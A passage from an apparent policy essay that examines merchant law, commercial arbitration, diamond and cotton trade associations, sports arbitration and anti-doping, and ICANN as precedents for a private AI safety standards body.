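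The threat of a ban often worked badly. London put the fair wardens off for seven years over a debt, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with the matter. The fairs had also flourished for about eighty years before the wardens used bans to collect debts, so bans can't explain their success.

Some of the 1990 argument survives. The paper reported that the fairs jailed cheats and controlled who could enter, and it allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges. Its mathematics does not depend on who employs the judge. Edwards and Ogilvie also accept that reputation must have played some part, as it does in every economy. The count of Champagne could not jail a debtor who had already crossed the Alps, so exclusion from the fairs and reputation had some role in such cases, as did the home courts of Flemish and Italian cities. The model shows that private enforcement is possible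 under certain conditions, but Champagne is not an example of it.

The end of the Champagne fairs shows the risk of relying on a state. The counts of Champagne had protected the fairs, but the county passed to the French crown in 1285, and the fairs were ruined when the crown put other aims first. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. The crown had already imprisoned Italian merchants and made them pay to go on trading. According to the tax records that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

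### Was there one merchant law?

Kadens disputes the claim that merchants shared a single customary law. Most people at a medieval fair were local, and came to buy food, livestock, salt or rough cloth. Even Ypres, one of the most important Flemish towns in the trade, seems to have sent few merchants to the Champagne fairs. A document from 1277, supposedly signed by all of them, has eleven names on it. Kadens sees no reason why everyone else would have given up local law for the convenience of a few foreigners. Lords and towns also regulated business hours, weights, quality and sometimes prices, which left little for custom to settle.

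The customs that did exist varied. English wool merchants used one measure of weight at home and another in Calais. Merchants in many ports agreed that after a shipwreck they owed freight only on the goods that were saved, but they disagreed about how much. The law of Lübeck contained one rule requiring half the freight and another requiring all of it. Under the statutes of the Hanseatic League of trading cities, the amount could depend on how far the ship had got. Danzig's court ruled one way in the 1420s and another in 1486.

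In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, Kadens (2012) argues that a custom usually can't move to a new place and stay the same. Merchants didn't need customs to be the same everywhere, because local brokers who knew a town's rules made deals possible for foreigners who did not. She argues that the practices that did spread came mostly from contracts and statutes.

Even the name "law merchant" is misleading. It was a late thirteenth-century English phrase for certain quicker court procedures. Kadens traces the idea of a universal law of merchants largely to seventeenth-century English polemicists, who were arguing over which courts should hear commercial cases. Dyble shows how twentieth-century writers expanded the idea, above all the jurist Clive Schmitthoff, who in the 1960s presented merchant law as independent of territorial states. According to Dyble, historians working in the archives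 have found "virtually no evidence" of a universal customary law.

Merchants did run some private courts. Flemish guilds trading in England forbade their members to use the English courts and sent their disputes to a judge the members elected. This was private government, but it applied to people from one town who depended on the same guild for their living. It is poor evidence for a law covering strangers, because each guild preferred its own rules.

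The economist Peter Leeson, in *One More Time With Feeling*, defends private trade law against three objections: that international trade was too small until recently for medieval merchant law to have mattered, that private judges have always had state power behind them, and that merchant law is a myth with little or no role in commerce today. He argues that the evidence contradicts all three.

The size of medieval trade seems irrelevant, since a small trade can be well or badly governed. Defenders of the old story are right that no early medieval ruler could seize a debtor's goods in another country. They also say that the authorities at fairs kept the peace but did not normally judge disputes between foreigners. The Champagne records contradict this, at least for the greatest fairs, where the count in 1245 took some Italian and Provençal merchants under his own personal jurisdiction. Leeson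 has a much better case in modern commerce.

### Arbitration and the treaty behind it

A company selling machinery abroad doesn't want to sue in its customer's home courts, where the law and language are unfamiliar and the judge may favour a local firm. The customer feels the same way about the seller's courts. So they write a clause into the contract sending any dispute to arbitration, and they can choose the place, the arbitrators and the law that applies. Many use an institution such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose cases in 2000 involved nearly 1,500 parties from about 120 countries. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?* (Leeson, 2008) cites estimates that 90% of international commercial contracts contain an arbitration clause.

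The figure shows how many traders want private judges, but not that they want private law, since most parties choose a national law, such as England's or Switzerland's, for the arbitrators to apply. In a few trades, private rules do dominate. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* cites a 1997 estimate by an official of the Liverpool cotton exchange that its association's rules governed about half of all international cotton contracts.

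An arbitrator cannot seize a losing party's property. In Leeson's example, a Bulgarian importer orders grade A leather from an Argentinian exporter and receives grade B. The arbitrator orders the exporter to pay, but he refuses. Under the New York Convention of 1958, a United Nations treaty, the importer can take the award to the courts of Argentina, which must enforce it. By 2003, 134 countries had joined, though 43 of them had promised to enforce only awards in commercial matters. The treaty backs nearly all cross-border arbitration, including in sport. This requires rather little of governments, because private arbitrators decide the disputes and the state only enforces the awards.

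Losing parties rarely make the winner go to court. The ICC estimates that they comply voluntarily with 90% of its awards. The figure is ambiguous, as Leeson himself points out. Companies may pay to protect their reputations, but a credible threat of court enforcement would also produce a high rate of voluntary payment.

Leeson tried to measure how much the treaty had added to trade. Using data on 157 countries over about half a century, he compared trade between pairs of countries that had joined with trade between pairs that had not, controlling for distance, income, language, colonial history and trade agreements, among other things. He found that membership raised trade by 15% to 38%. That effect is large enough to matter but small beside the thirteenfold growth in world exports since 1960, and Leeson concludes that state enforcement helps trade but is not essential to it.

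The estimate may be too high, since countries that expect their trade to grow have more reason to join. But the treaty is only one layer of state enforcement. Traders in countries that had not joined still had courts at home to uphold their contracts, regulators to supervise their banks, and police to protect their warehouses. Leeson therefore compared trade with more state support to trade with less. His result is good evidence that private arrangements can sustain a great deal of commerce when courts abroad are unreliable, but it cannot show what would happen without any state enforcement.

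*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014), a theoretical analysis, finds that communities and courts support cooperation in different kinds of deals, but that courts can also make community enforcement less effective. One likely reason is that exclusion from his community hurts a trader less if he can still do business with strangers under contracts that a court will enforce.

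### Diamonds and cotton

The best evidence for private enforcement comes from two modern trades that Lisa Bernstein, a law professor, studied in detail. Drahozal's *Private Ordering and International Commercial Arbitration* treats the trade associations in Bernstein's work as the model case of private ordering. Their arbitrators usually back an award with a threat such as expulsion, whereas the winner of an ordinary international arbitration can go to court to enforce the award.

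*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Dealers there made binding sales with a handshake and the Yiddish words "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing). Each member promised in writing to take any dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. If he went to court instead, the club could fine or expel him, and the court would refuse the case because he had agreed to arbitrate.

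The club kept judgments secret as long as the loser paid promptly, so a dealer who lost a case could save his reputation by paying. Similarly, in the model of Milgrom and colleagues, a trader who pays what he owes has a clean record. The threat extended abroad because the club belonged to a federation of twenty diamond exchanges, or bourses. A member of one could trade at all of them, and each had to enforce the others' judgments as far as its national law allowed.

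Several conditions made this work, some of them rare. About 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a club member's hands, so a dealer without access to the clubs was at a disadvantage. Further up the supply chain, the De Beers cartel controlled 80–85% of the world's supply of rough stones. It sold them to between 150 and 200 chosen buyers, and gave better stones to those who followed its rules.

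The club also knew a good deal about its members. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object. After admission he spent two years on probation. An outsider could trade in the hall only if a member accepted full financial responsibility for him. News of a dealer's conduct spread very quickly through the bourses, and dealers who thought gossip had wronged them posted rebuttals on the notice board.

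Family and religion strengthened the commercial penalties. Barak Richman, who studied New York's diamond merchants, explains that they deal honestly even when they are about to retire and have no future deals to lose, because they want their children to inherit a valuable business. He adds that ultra-Orthodox Jews do much of the work that requires handling other people's stones. These workers value their place in the community more than anything they could gain by stealing a diamond and fleeing, a safeguard that few industries have.

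A breach in the diamond trade also had an obvious victim, a member who knew that something had gone wrong and wanted his money, so the club didn't have to search for violations. Nor did it ask anybody to act for the benefit of outsiders. Bernstein concludes that private norms displace legal rules in a market only where traders find that following the norms "advances their own self-interest". Members would have gained much less by staying if the club had asked them to give up profitable sales to protect strangers, as an AI safety regime would sometimes have to.

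Cotton is a useful comparison because the trade doesn't rely on one close-knit religious community. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) finds that the American industry has "almost entirely opted out" of public law. Merchants and mills trade under rules that their own associations wrote, and merchant tribunals decide their disputes. The two sides' associations jointly adopt the rules for sales between merchants and mills, so neither side sets the terms alone.

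Cotton traders can also bring in a neutral specialist to judge whether a shipment matches the contract. The specialist can tell whether the fibre is below the promised grade, which is enough to decide who owes what. But Bernstein notes that the specialist can't tell whether the seller cheated or made a mistake, or whether the buyer honestly believed there was a fault. Other merchants need to know this to decide whom to stop trusting, so the trade still needs people who know each other's records.

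Even when merchants can punish cheats without the state's help, they need the state to tolerate the punishment, because excluding someone can be illegal. When competitors agree not to deal with somebody, they may be punishing a cheat or getting rid of a rival, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. Under American antitrust law, a court could find that even an efficient reputation system rests on an illegal agreement among competitors.

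The diamond trade was already changing when Bernstein studied it. In the late 1970s the Gemological Institute of America began issuing certificates that graded polished stones, and people with little expertise could enter the business. Younger dealers, who knew their trading partners less well, often wrote down the main terms of a deal that their elders would have settled with a handshake. For some transactions, dealers had gradually begun to use written contracts that a court could enforce.

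## How does sport make one set of rules bind athletes everywhere?

Diamond dealers obeyed their club because they could hardly do business outside it. International sports associations have similar power over far more people, most of whom will never meet the officials who govern them. A sprinter in Jamaica and a skater in Germany follow rules written by private associations in Monaco and Switzerland because those associations decide who may compete.

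### From the entry form to Lausanne

Duval traces each federation's monopoly over its sport to the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which recognises only one federation per sport. Each federation sets the rules of play, runs the main competitions and punishes doping, match-fixing and other misconduct. National associations must adopt the federation's rules to belong to it, and clubs must adopt their national association's rules. A runner who joins a club in Nairobi is therefore subject to the rules of the club, the national association and World Athletics, the federation in Monaco.

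Some federations check compliance before an athlete can compete. A footballer who moves to a club abroad can't play until her new national association has a transfer certificate. To get one, the club must enter her contract documents into a computer system controlled by FIFA, football's world federation.

Athletes at international level accept the rules directly. In 2018 the South African runner Caster Semenya challenged regulations that required some women to lower their natural testosterone. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) noted in *Semenya v. Switzerland* that any woman who entered one of the affected races thereby agreed, "whether or not confirmed in writing", to obey the regulations and to take any dispute about them only to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

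Three arbitrators usually hear an appeal against a federation. The athlete picks one from the CAS list, the federation picks another, and a CAS official picks the chair. The panel examines the facts and the law afresh, so it can correct a federation's mistakes as well as check its procedure.

The only ordinary appeal is to Switzerland's supreme court (the Swiss Federal Tribunal), and it mostly covers procedural faults, such as a panel refusing to hear one side. The judges can review the substance of an award only for a clash with public policy, which they take to mean values that should underpin any legal system. Haynes (2026), in *Semenya v. Switzerland. Application No. 10934/21*, notes that they have overturned only one award on that ground. The case concerned Matuzalem, a Brazilian footballer who owed a former club nearly €12 million for breaking his contract. FIFA was ready to keep him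 out of football until he paid, however long that took, and in 2012 the judges found this an intolerable limit on his freedom.

The New York Convention makes CAS awards enforceable abroad, but a federation rarely needs a court to enforce them. It leaves the athlete off the start list, and every national association that wants to stay a member does the same. Courts elsewhere have usually declined to intervene. In 2008 an American judge refused to help the sprinter Justin Gatlin, who was serving a doping ban, even though he thought the decision against Gatlin was "capricious and arbitrary".

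Governments have given way too. FIFA requires national associations to run their affairs without political interference, and it suspends those whose governments meddle. Suspension keeps the national team from playing, which few ministers want to explain to voters. Meier and García's *Protecting Private Transnational Authority against Public Intervention* (2015) found that such conflicts between 2003 and 2013 always ended as FIFA wanted.

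### Who controls the court?

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which opened in 1984. In the early years, according to McLaren's *Twenty-Five Years of the CAS*, the IOC paid all of the court's costs, could change its statutes and had a large say in appointing its members. CAS's *History* counts only 76 cases in the first ten years, against more than 12,000 by the end of 2025. Its caseload began to grow when federations wrote CAS into their own statutes, starting with the equestrian federation in 1991.

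Elmar Gundel, a professional rider, used that clause in 1992, after the equestrian federation had disqualified, fined and suspended him over a doped horse. CAS cut his suspension from three months to one. He then asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal to set the award aside, arguing that CAS was not independent enough to be a real court of arbitration. The Tribunal ruled against him in March 1993. It held that CAS was sufficiently independent of the equestrian federation, but warned that its links with the IOC were open to question, so a case with the IOC as a party might have gone the other way.

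In June 1994 the IOC, the associations of international federations and the association of national Olympic committees agreed in Paris to put CAS under a new body, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS). ICAS now runs and finances CAS, writes its procedural code and chooses the arbitrators on its list.

The same three groups appoint the members of ICAS, directly or indirectly. The 1994 reform therefore moved control of CAS from the IOC alone to the sports organisations collectively. Athletes' unions do not appoint any members. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that governing bodies "exercise structural control" over sports arbitration.

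CAS does rule against federations, sometimes on matters they care about deeply. In 2015 it suspended an earlier version of the testosterone rules, in a case brought by the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand, because the athletics federation had not proved that the women affected had a large enough advantage. On 30 October 2026, CAS (2026) ordered the ice hockey federation to readmit Russian teams to its championships, after finding too little evidence for the federation's safety concerns. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that federations control the court. They are weaker evidence about the court's structure, since arbitrators who want more work have some reason not to upset the people who choose the list of arbitrators, and no single award can show whether that incentive affects rulings.

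### What European courts now require

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, challenged this system in court. In 2009 the International Skating Union banned her for two years because of unusual blood values, although she had never failed a drug test. CAS upheld the ban and the Swiss court rejected her appeal, so she sued in Germany. In 2015 a Munich appeal court ruled that the arbitration clause was invalid, because a monopoly federation had made her accept a tribunal whose list of arbitrators the sports bodies controlled. Germany's highest civil court reversed that decision in 2016.

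In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Pechstein's case and that of Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer. It held that Pechstein's arbitration was compulsory, since her only alternative was to stop skating for a living, and that CAS therefore had to give her the full guarantees of a fair trial. It found one breach, the refusal of a public hearing, and CAS later changed its rules so that athletes in disciplinary cases can ask for one. Bantekas and Mercado Jaén (2025), in *Addressing the Unfettered Authority of Sport Governing Bodies through EU Competition Law*, call the court's ruling paradoxical, because the judges accepted that athletes had no choice about arbitration, yet rejected the complaint that the federations' influence over appointments made CAS biased. Germany's constitutional court revived Pechstein's lawsuit in 2022, also because she had been refused a public hearing,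 and she and the federation settled in 2025, almost sixteen years after the ban.

Semenya's case addressed in more detail what a court must examine. Under the 2018 regulations, an athlete with certain differences of sex development could run races from 400 metres to a mile only if she brought her blood testosterone below 5 nanomoles per litre for six months and kept it there for as long as she wanted to compete. Semenya, twice Olympic champion at 800 metres, refused the hormone treatment, whose side effects she had already experienced. In 2019 CAS found the rules discriminatory on their face but justified as a way of keeping women's races fair. The Swiss court upheld the award in 2020.

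In July 2025, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that the Swiss court had not given Semenya a fair hearing. It reasoned that federations exercise powers close to those of a public body. Swiss judges must therefore carry out a "particularly rigorous examination" when a federation forces an athlete to bring a dispute to CAS and the dispute touches rights that Swiss law treats as fundamental. The Grand Chamber found that the Swiss court had not done this. For example, Semenya's testosterone had swung between 0.5 and 7.85 during treatment, so an athlete could follow the treatment exactly and still break the limit. CAS had noticed this problem but set it aside as speculative, and the Swiss court did not pursue it. Nor did the court look closely at the weak evidence for applying the rules to some distances, or at the risk that a woman's sudden absence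 from a race would reveal her medical history.

The judges voted 13 to 4 not to decide whether the rules were discriminatory. Because Semenya lives in South Africa and World Athletics is in Monaco, the majority held that Switzerland was responsible only for the fairness of its own court proceedings. Haynes thinks this lets a federation impose harmful rules on people abroad and send all their complaints to a country that doesn't have to examine the harm. *The Legal Implications of the Semenya Ruling from a Swiss perspective* (Weible, Cerqueira and Viret, 2025) answers that Monaco is responsible for what associations in Monaco do. This is legally sound but of little use to an athlete whose entry conditions forbid her to sue in Monaco.

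A month later the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court, decided a case involving RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. The club had sold a share of the economic rights in some of its players to a Maltese company, Doyen Sports. FIFA forbids such deals, so it fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the punishment. When the club argued in Belgium that FIFA's rule broke EU law, the Belgian courts held that the CAS award had settled the matter.

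The CJEU disagreed. *Football* (2025), the summary it issued with the judgment, says that national courts in the EU must be able to review CAS awards in depth against the fundamental rules of EU law, and must ignore any national law or federation rule that prevents this. They must also be able to order a federation that has broken competition law to stop, as well as award damages. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that this could disrupt the whole system of review. Courts normally check an arbitral award when somebody asks them to annul or enforce it, but under the new ruling a judge may have to reopen one whenever it comes up in a dispute about sport as a business in the EU.

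None of these courts abolished compulsory arbitration. They accept that a sport with competitors from everywhere needs one tribunal. If judges decided that CAS is not a proper tribunal, as Judge Kateřina Šimáčková argued in *Semenya*, its awards would become decisions of the federations. Weible and colleagues expect that athletes would then have to sue each federation in its home country, and that CAS would probably not survive.

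Sport has adjusted cautiously since 2025. World Athletics replaced the disputed regulations in September of that year, and Semenya's lawyer announced in October that she would not reopen her Swiss case, though the runner told DW "We are forever fighting." In December the Swiss court heard the case of a Norwegian footballer who had left his Russian club during the war in Ukraine and owed it more than €3 million. Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026) reports that the judges kept their narrow approach and held that the reasoning on forced arbitration in *Semenya* does not extend to ordinary contract disputes between players and clubs. In January 2026 the court annulled the CAS award that had taken an Olympic bronze medal from the American gymnast Jordan Chiles, but only because new evidence had come to light.

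UEFA, which runs European football, has gone furthest. Since July 2026 its statutes have allowed CAS panels to have their legal seat in Dublin for a wide range of disputes. Mondaq's *Dublin expected as the venue for CAS sports arbitrations after UEFA reform* links the choice to the CJEU's rulings, since an Irish court, unlike a Swiss one, can apply EU law and refer questions to the CJEU. UEFA is choosing which state will supervise it, but it has had to choose one whose courts have these powers.

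### Catching people who hide what they do

The disputes described so far were about facts that everyone could see. But athletes who dope hide it, often with help from a doctor, a coach and a supplier, so doping cases are the best available evidence on whether a private regime can find hidden breaches.

The modern anti-doping system began after French customs officers stopped a Festina cycling team car on its way to the 1998 Tour de France and found it full of drugs. Sport's own testers had missed the doping. The IOC then pushed to create the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Swiss foundation based in Montreal. Governments pay half its budget and the Olympic movement pays the other half.

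The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which first took effect in 2004. Federations and national Olympic committees copy the Code into their own rules, which bind athletes. FIFA resisted at first, but the Olympic Charter makes the Code compulsory for the whole Olympic movement. Governments cannot sign a private code, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention that commits them to the Code's principles, and nearly every country has now joined.

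The rules are harsher than most criminal law. An athlete is responsible for any banned substance in her body, however it got there. Top athletes must tell testers where they will be for one hour of every day, and three missed tests or filing failures within a year count as a violation. Hindering a tester is also a violation. The Italian figure skater Carolina Kostner missed 21 months of competition because she had told a tester that her boyfriend, the race walker Alex Schwazer, was not at home. Schwazer later tested positive for EPO, which raises the red blood cell count.

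National agencies and federations do most of the testing, and Duval describes WADA's capacity to investigate them as weak. In 2017 WADA had 98 employees and a budget of about $30 million. The system therefore relies on the honesty of bodies that may prefer their own athletes to win.

Russia exploited this from at least 2011 to 2015, when the sports ministry and the national laboratory in Moscow concealed positive samples. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed sealed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night. Security service officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and the laboratory replaced the urine with clean samples frozen months earlier. Richard McLaren, a law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that the scheme had benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports.

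The tests uncovered none of this. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began sending WADA information in 2010. WADA said it had no power to investigate at the time, and he and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, took their story to German television in 2014. The head of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled to the United States and described the bottle-swapping to *The New York Times* in 2016.

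Russia's punishment was milder than an individual caught doping would expect. WADA barred Russia for four years in 2019, and CAS halved the term a year later. Russian athletes with no proven part in the scheme could still compete under the initials of their Olympic committee, and they won 71 medals at the Tokyo Games. Letting them compete was reasonable, since many of them may have been clean. The case also shows how much harder it is to exclude a member whose absence would hurt the competition.

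Another case has divided WADA's funders. Early in 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. China's anti-doping agency attributed the positive tests to traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen, and did not punish the swimmers or announce the results. WADA did not appeal, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The case became public only in April 2024, when journalists reported it. Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor whom WADA hired to review its conduct, found no favouritism towards China and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable. Travis Tygart, who runs the American anti-doping agency, continued to accuse WADA of helping to bury the case. Because of the secrecy, rival swimmers could not judge the explanation for themselves.

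The US government responded by withholding its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million, the largest contribution from any single country, and lost its eligibility for a seat on WADA's governing bodies. The IOC had already awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City with a clause that lets it withdraw them if the United States undermines WADA's authority. A 2020 US law named after Rodchenkov allows American prosecutors to charge people who organise doping at international events.

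### How much doping does testing miss?

Laboratories find a banned substance in roughly 1% of the samples they analyse each year. That could mean few athletes dope or few dopers get caught. Ulrich, Pope, Cléret and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, tried to find out by surveying athletes at the 2011 world championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha later that year.

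Athletes are unlikely to admit to doping on an ordinary questionnaire, so the researchers designed one in which a "yes" did not reveal whether an athlete had doped. Each athlete thought of a birthday without revealing it. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past twelve months.

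Researchers can still estimate π, the share of athletes who doped, from the overall share of yes answers. About two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and a share π of them say yes. The other third get the harmless question, and half of them say yes. The overall share of yes answers should therefore be ⅔π + ⅙. If 46% of athletes say yes, π is about 44%.

The published estimate of doping was 43.6% of athletes at Daegu and 57.1% at Doha. The Daegu figure has a margin of about four points either way and is based on some 1,200 athletes. Drug tests detected doping in 0.5% of athletes at Daegu and 3.6% at Doha.

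The two sets of figures measure different things. A urine test can detect only what is in the body that day, while the survey covered a whole year, including training months when athletes expect few tests. Some respondents may also have misread the instructions or answered carelessly, which can raise the survey's estimate. Ulrich and colleagues simulated many kinds of wrong answer and concluded that they had probably not overstated how common doping was.

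Andrea Petróczi, who had worked on the survey, later made new estimates with Cruyff, de Hon and other colleagues in *Hidden Figures* (2022), using a second set of questions from the same events. Athletes saw four harmless statements and one about doping, and reported only how many were true of them. Each harmless statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average without doping would be 2, and the excess over 2 estimates the share of athletes who had doped. This method gave about 21% for Daegu and 11% for Doha. The earlier estimate for Doha was 57%, and such a large gap is a reason not to trust either number much.

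Blood samples from Daegu support a figure in the lower range. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes During the Introduction of the Athlete Biological Passport* (Faiss, Saugy, Zollinger and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 18% of the endurance athletes there had manipulated their blood, which is only one way of cheating. Even 21% is about forty times the rate of positive tests at the championships.

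In 2015 the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich worked, complained that the athletics federation was blocking publication of the survey. The federation replied that it had serious doubts about the interpretation of the results. A British parliamentary committee then published a draft, and the journal article came out two years later.

Testing does more good than the 1% suggests, because it forces cheats to use smaller doses and less effective drugs, and because laboratories keep samples and can retest them years later with better methods. The IOC retested some of the urine it had stored from the 2008 and 2012 Games and caught more than a hundred athletes who had passed at the time.

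### A competition with no drug rules

Athletes who disliked these rules had nowhere else to compete until the Enhanced Games, a commercial competition held in Las Vegas in May 2026. Its organisers let swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters take performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. They promised $250,000 to the winner of each event and $1 million for beating the world record in the 50-metre freestyle or the 100-metre sprint.

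Ben Proud, a British swimmer with an Olympic silver medal, joined the Enhanced Games in 2025. He said he would have to win a world title every year for 13 years to earn what one victory there would pay. Most of the others who joined had retired, were near the end of their careers or were already in trouble with drug testers. An athlete who could still compete in two more Olympics had much more to lose by joining.

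In June 2025 World Aquatics, the swimming federation, gave athletes a stronger reason not to leave by passing a rule to exclude anyone who competes in, coaches for or supports an event that allows banned drugs. The Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming for $800 million under American antitrust law, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the case that November.

A European court might examine such a rule more closely. The International Skating Union once threatened skaters with bans of up to life for racing in events it had not approved, and in December 2023 the CJEU confirmed that this broke EU competition law. Federations may still restrict rivals if the restriction is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the integrity of sport. Keeping drug users out of clean races probably meets that test, but punishing a physiotherapist for working a week in Las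 Vegas might not.

The Enhanced Games did little damage to the system their athletes left, because those athletes mostly risked their own health and the athletes who stayed could ignore them.

### Where AI developers differ from athletes

If a developer left SAFA to train models without its rules, other people could not ignore it the way clean athletes could ignore the Enhanced Games. The developer would also give up much less than Proud did, since it has no Olympic title to lose. In sport, the closest equivalent to a large developer is a country such as Russia, whose absence hurts the event and whose officials can subvert the inspectors.

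Sport also has unusually good conditions for catching cheats. Events take place in public on known dates, urine samples can reveal doping, and rivals are eager to report cheats. Sport still misses most doping, and customs officers, whistleblowers and journalists made the biggest discoveries. Whether inspectors could do better inside an AI company depends on what they could see there, but regular tests alone are unlikely to be enough.

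The athletics federation wanted clean races, but it also wanted the public to believe that they were already clean. An AI standards body funded by developers would face a similar conflict whenever one of its tests went badly.

Sport's rules are weakest at protecting people outside sport. Host cities sign contracts with human rights and environmental conditions, and federations could in theory take the event away from a city that ignored those conditions. Duval writes that they are often disregarded because federations are reluctant or unable to intervene. By the time a breach becomes apparent, the stadium is half built and tickets are on sale, which makes it hard to move the event.

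## How does ICANN govern internet names by contract?

A sports federation can exclude an athlete because it runs the races that matter. ICANN, which is based in Los Angeles, has a similar power over internet names because it decides what goes into one short file that almost every computer on the internet relies on to find a website.

### The file at the top

Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those addresses. When someone types redcross.org, their internet provider's computers read the name from right to left. Unless they have stored the answer from an earlier visit, they query a root server to find the .org servers. The .org servers direct them to the servers responsible for redcross.org, which provide the address of the machine that hosts the website.

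Every root server has a copy of a file called the root zone. It lists the fewer than 1,500 top-level domains, or endings of names, such as .org, .com and .fr, with the addresses of the servers for each. If ICANN had the entry for .org deleted, more than ten million names would stop working within days, once computers had discarded the answers stored from earlier lookups.

No law obliges internet providers to use this file. Anybody can leave ICANN's system by publishing a rival root with a different list, and a few companies have done so, but hardly anyone has adopted them because a name is of little use if most people can't reach it. Browser makers have similar power over the companies that certify websites as genuine.

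### How the rules reach a florist in Lyon

A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending. The American company Verisign runs .com, and the non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org. Registrars such as GoDaddy sell the names to the public, and the holder of a name is called its registrant.

ICANN signs a contract with the registry of each generic ending, such as .com, and another with each registrar. Both contracts require the company to follow policies that ICANN adopts later, provided they come out of a consensus process that includes registries, registrars, trademark owners and non-commercial users. Registrars must also write some of the rules into their own contracts with customers. A florist in Lyon who buys a .com name therefore accepts ICANN's rules at the checkout without ever dealing with ICANN. Hornle (2008), in *The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Procedure*,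 describes this as regulation through a chain of contracts and thinks that the registrant's agreement is "in no sense voluntary".

ICANN can revoke the accreditation of a registrar that breaks its contract, and the registrar then loses the right to sell names under the generic endings. ICANN has done so to registrars that failed to carry out rulings in domain name disputes, as Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*. But fees from registries and registrars make up nearly all of ICANN's income, so it depends financially on the companies it supervises.

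The chain of contracts doesn't cover national endings such as .fr and .ru. ICANN lists them in the root, but local bodies run them, and most of those bodies have no contract requiring them to follow ICANN's policies. Even so, nearly 100 national endings use ICANN's dispute policy or a version of it, according to WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025).

### A creation of the US government

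In the internet's early decades Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the list of top-level domains under contracts with the US military's research agency. Network Solutions, a company that ran .com under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, began charging for names in 1995, and engineers, trademark owners and foreign governments argued about who should control the naming system. In January 1998 Postel asked the twelve operators of the root servers to copy the list from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and eight of them did. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told him to reverse the change, and he did so within days.

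That June the Commerce Department invited a private non-profit body to take over the work. ICANN incorporated in California in September 1998 and signed an agreement with the department two months later. The department still had to approve every change to the root file, though it seldom needed to use that power. In 2005 it asked ICANN to postpone approving .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, after thousands of Americans wrote to object. ICANN's board rejected the proposal in 2007.

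Other governments disliked one country having this role. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began revealing how widely American agencies spied on the internet, the Commerce Department offered to let its contract lapse if ICANN's community could design a replacement that did not put governments in charge. Designing it took two years. Four American states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

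### What replaced American oversight

The new arrangement gives power over the board to five groups within ICANN, which represent the generic endings, the national endings, the bodies that hand out numerical addresses, ordinary users, and governments. Acting together as the "Empowered Community", they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors. They can dismiss the whole board if four groups support it and no more than one objects. The community is an association under Californian law, so it can sue if the board ignores it.

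A company or person harmed by an ICANN decision can also request an independent review, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. The first such panel ruled in 2010 for the company seeking to run the .xxx domain. ICANN approved the domain a year later but maintained that the ruling was only advice. Under the 2016 bylaws, the rulings are binding.

Governments advise ICANN through a committee with more than 180 members. If no government formally objects to a piece of the committee's advice, ICANN's board can reject it only by a 60% vote and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. This gives states a good deal of influence but no veto.

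### One dispute, from complaint to court

ICANN's best-known rule is the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). It targets cybersquatting, the registration of a name that resembles somebody's trademark for an illegitimate purpose, such as selling the name to the trademark's owner at an inflated price. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, designed the procedure at the request of its member states, and ICANN adopted it in 1999.

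Jay Sallen of Massachusetts registered corinthians.com in 1998. Corinthians is one of Brazil's most popular football clubs, and in 2000 the company that licensed the club's name complained to WIPO.

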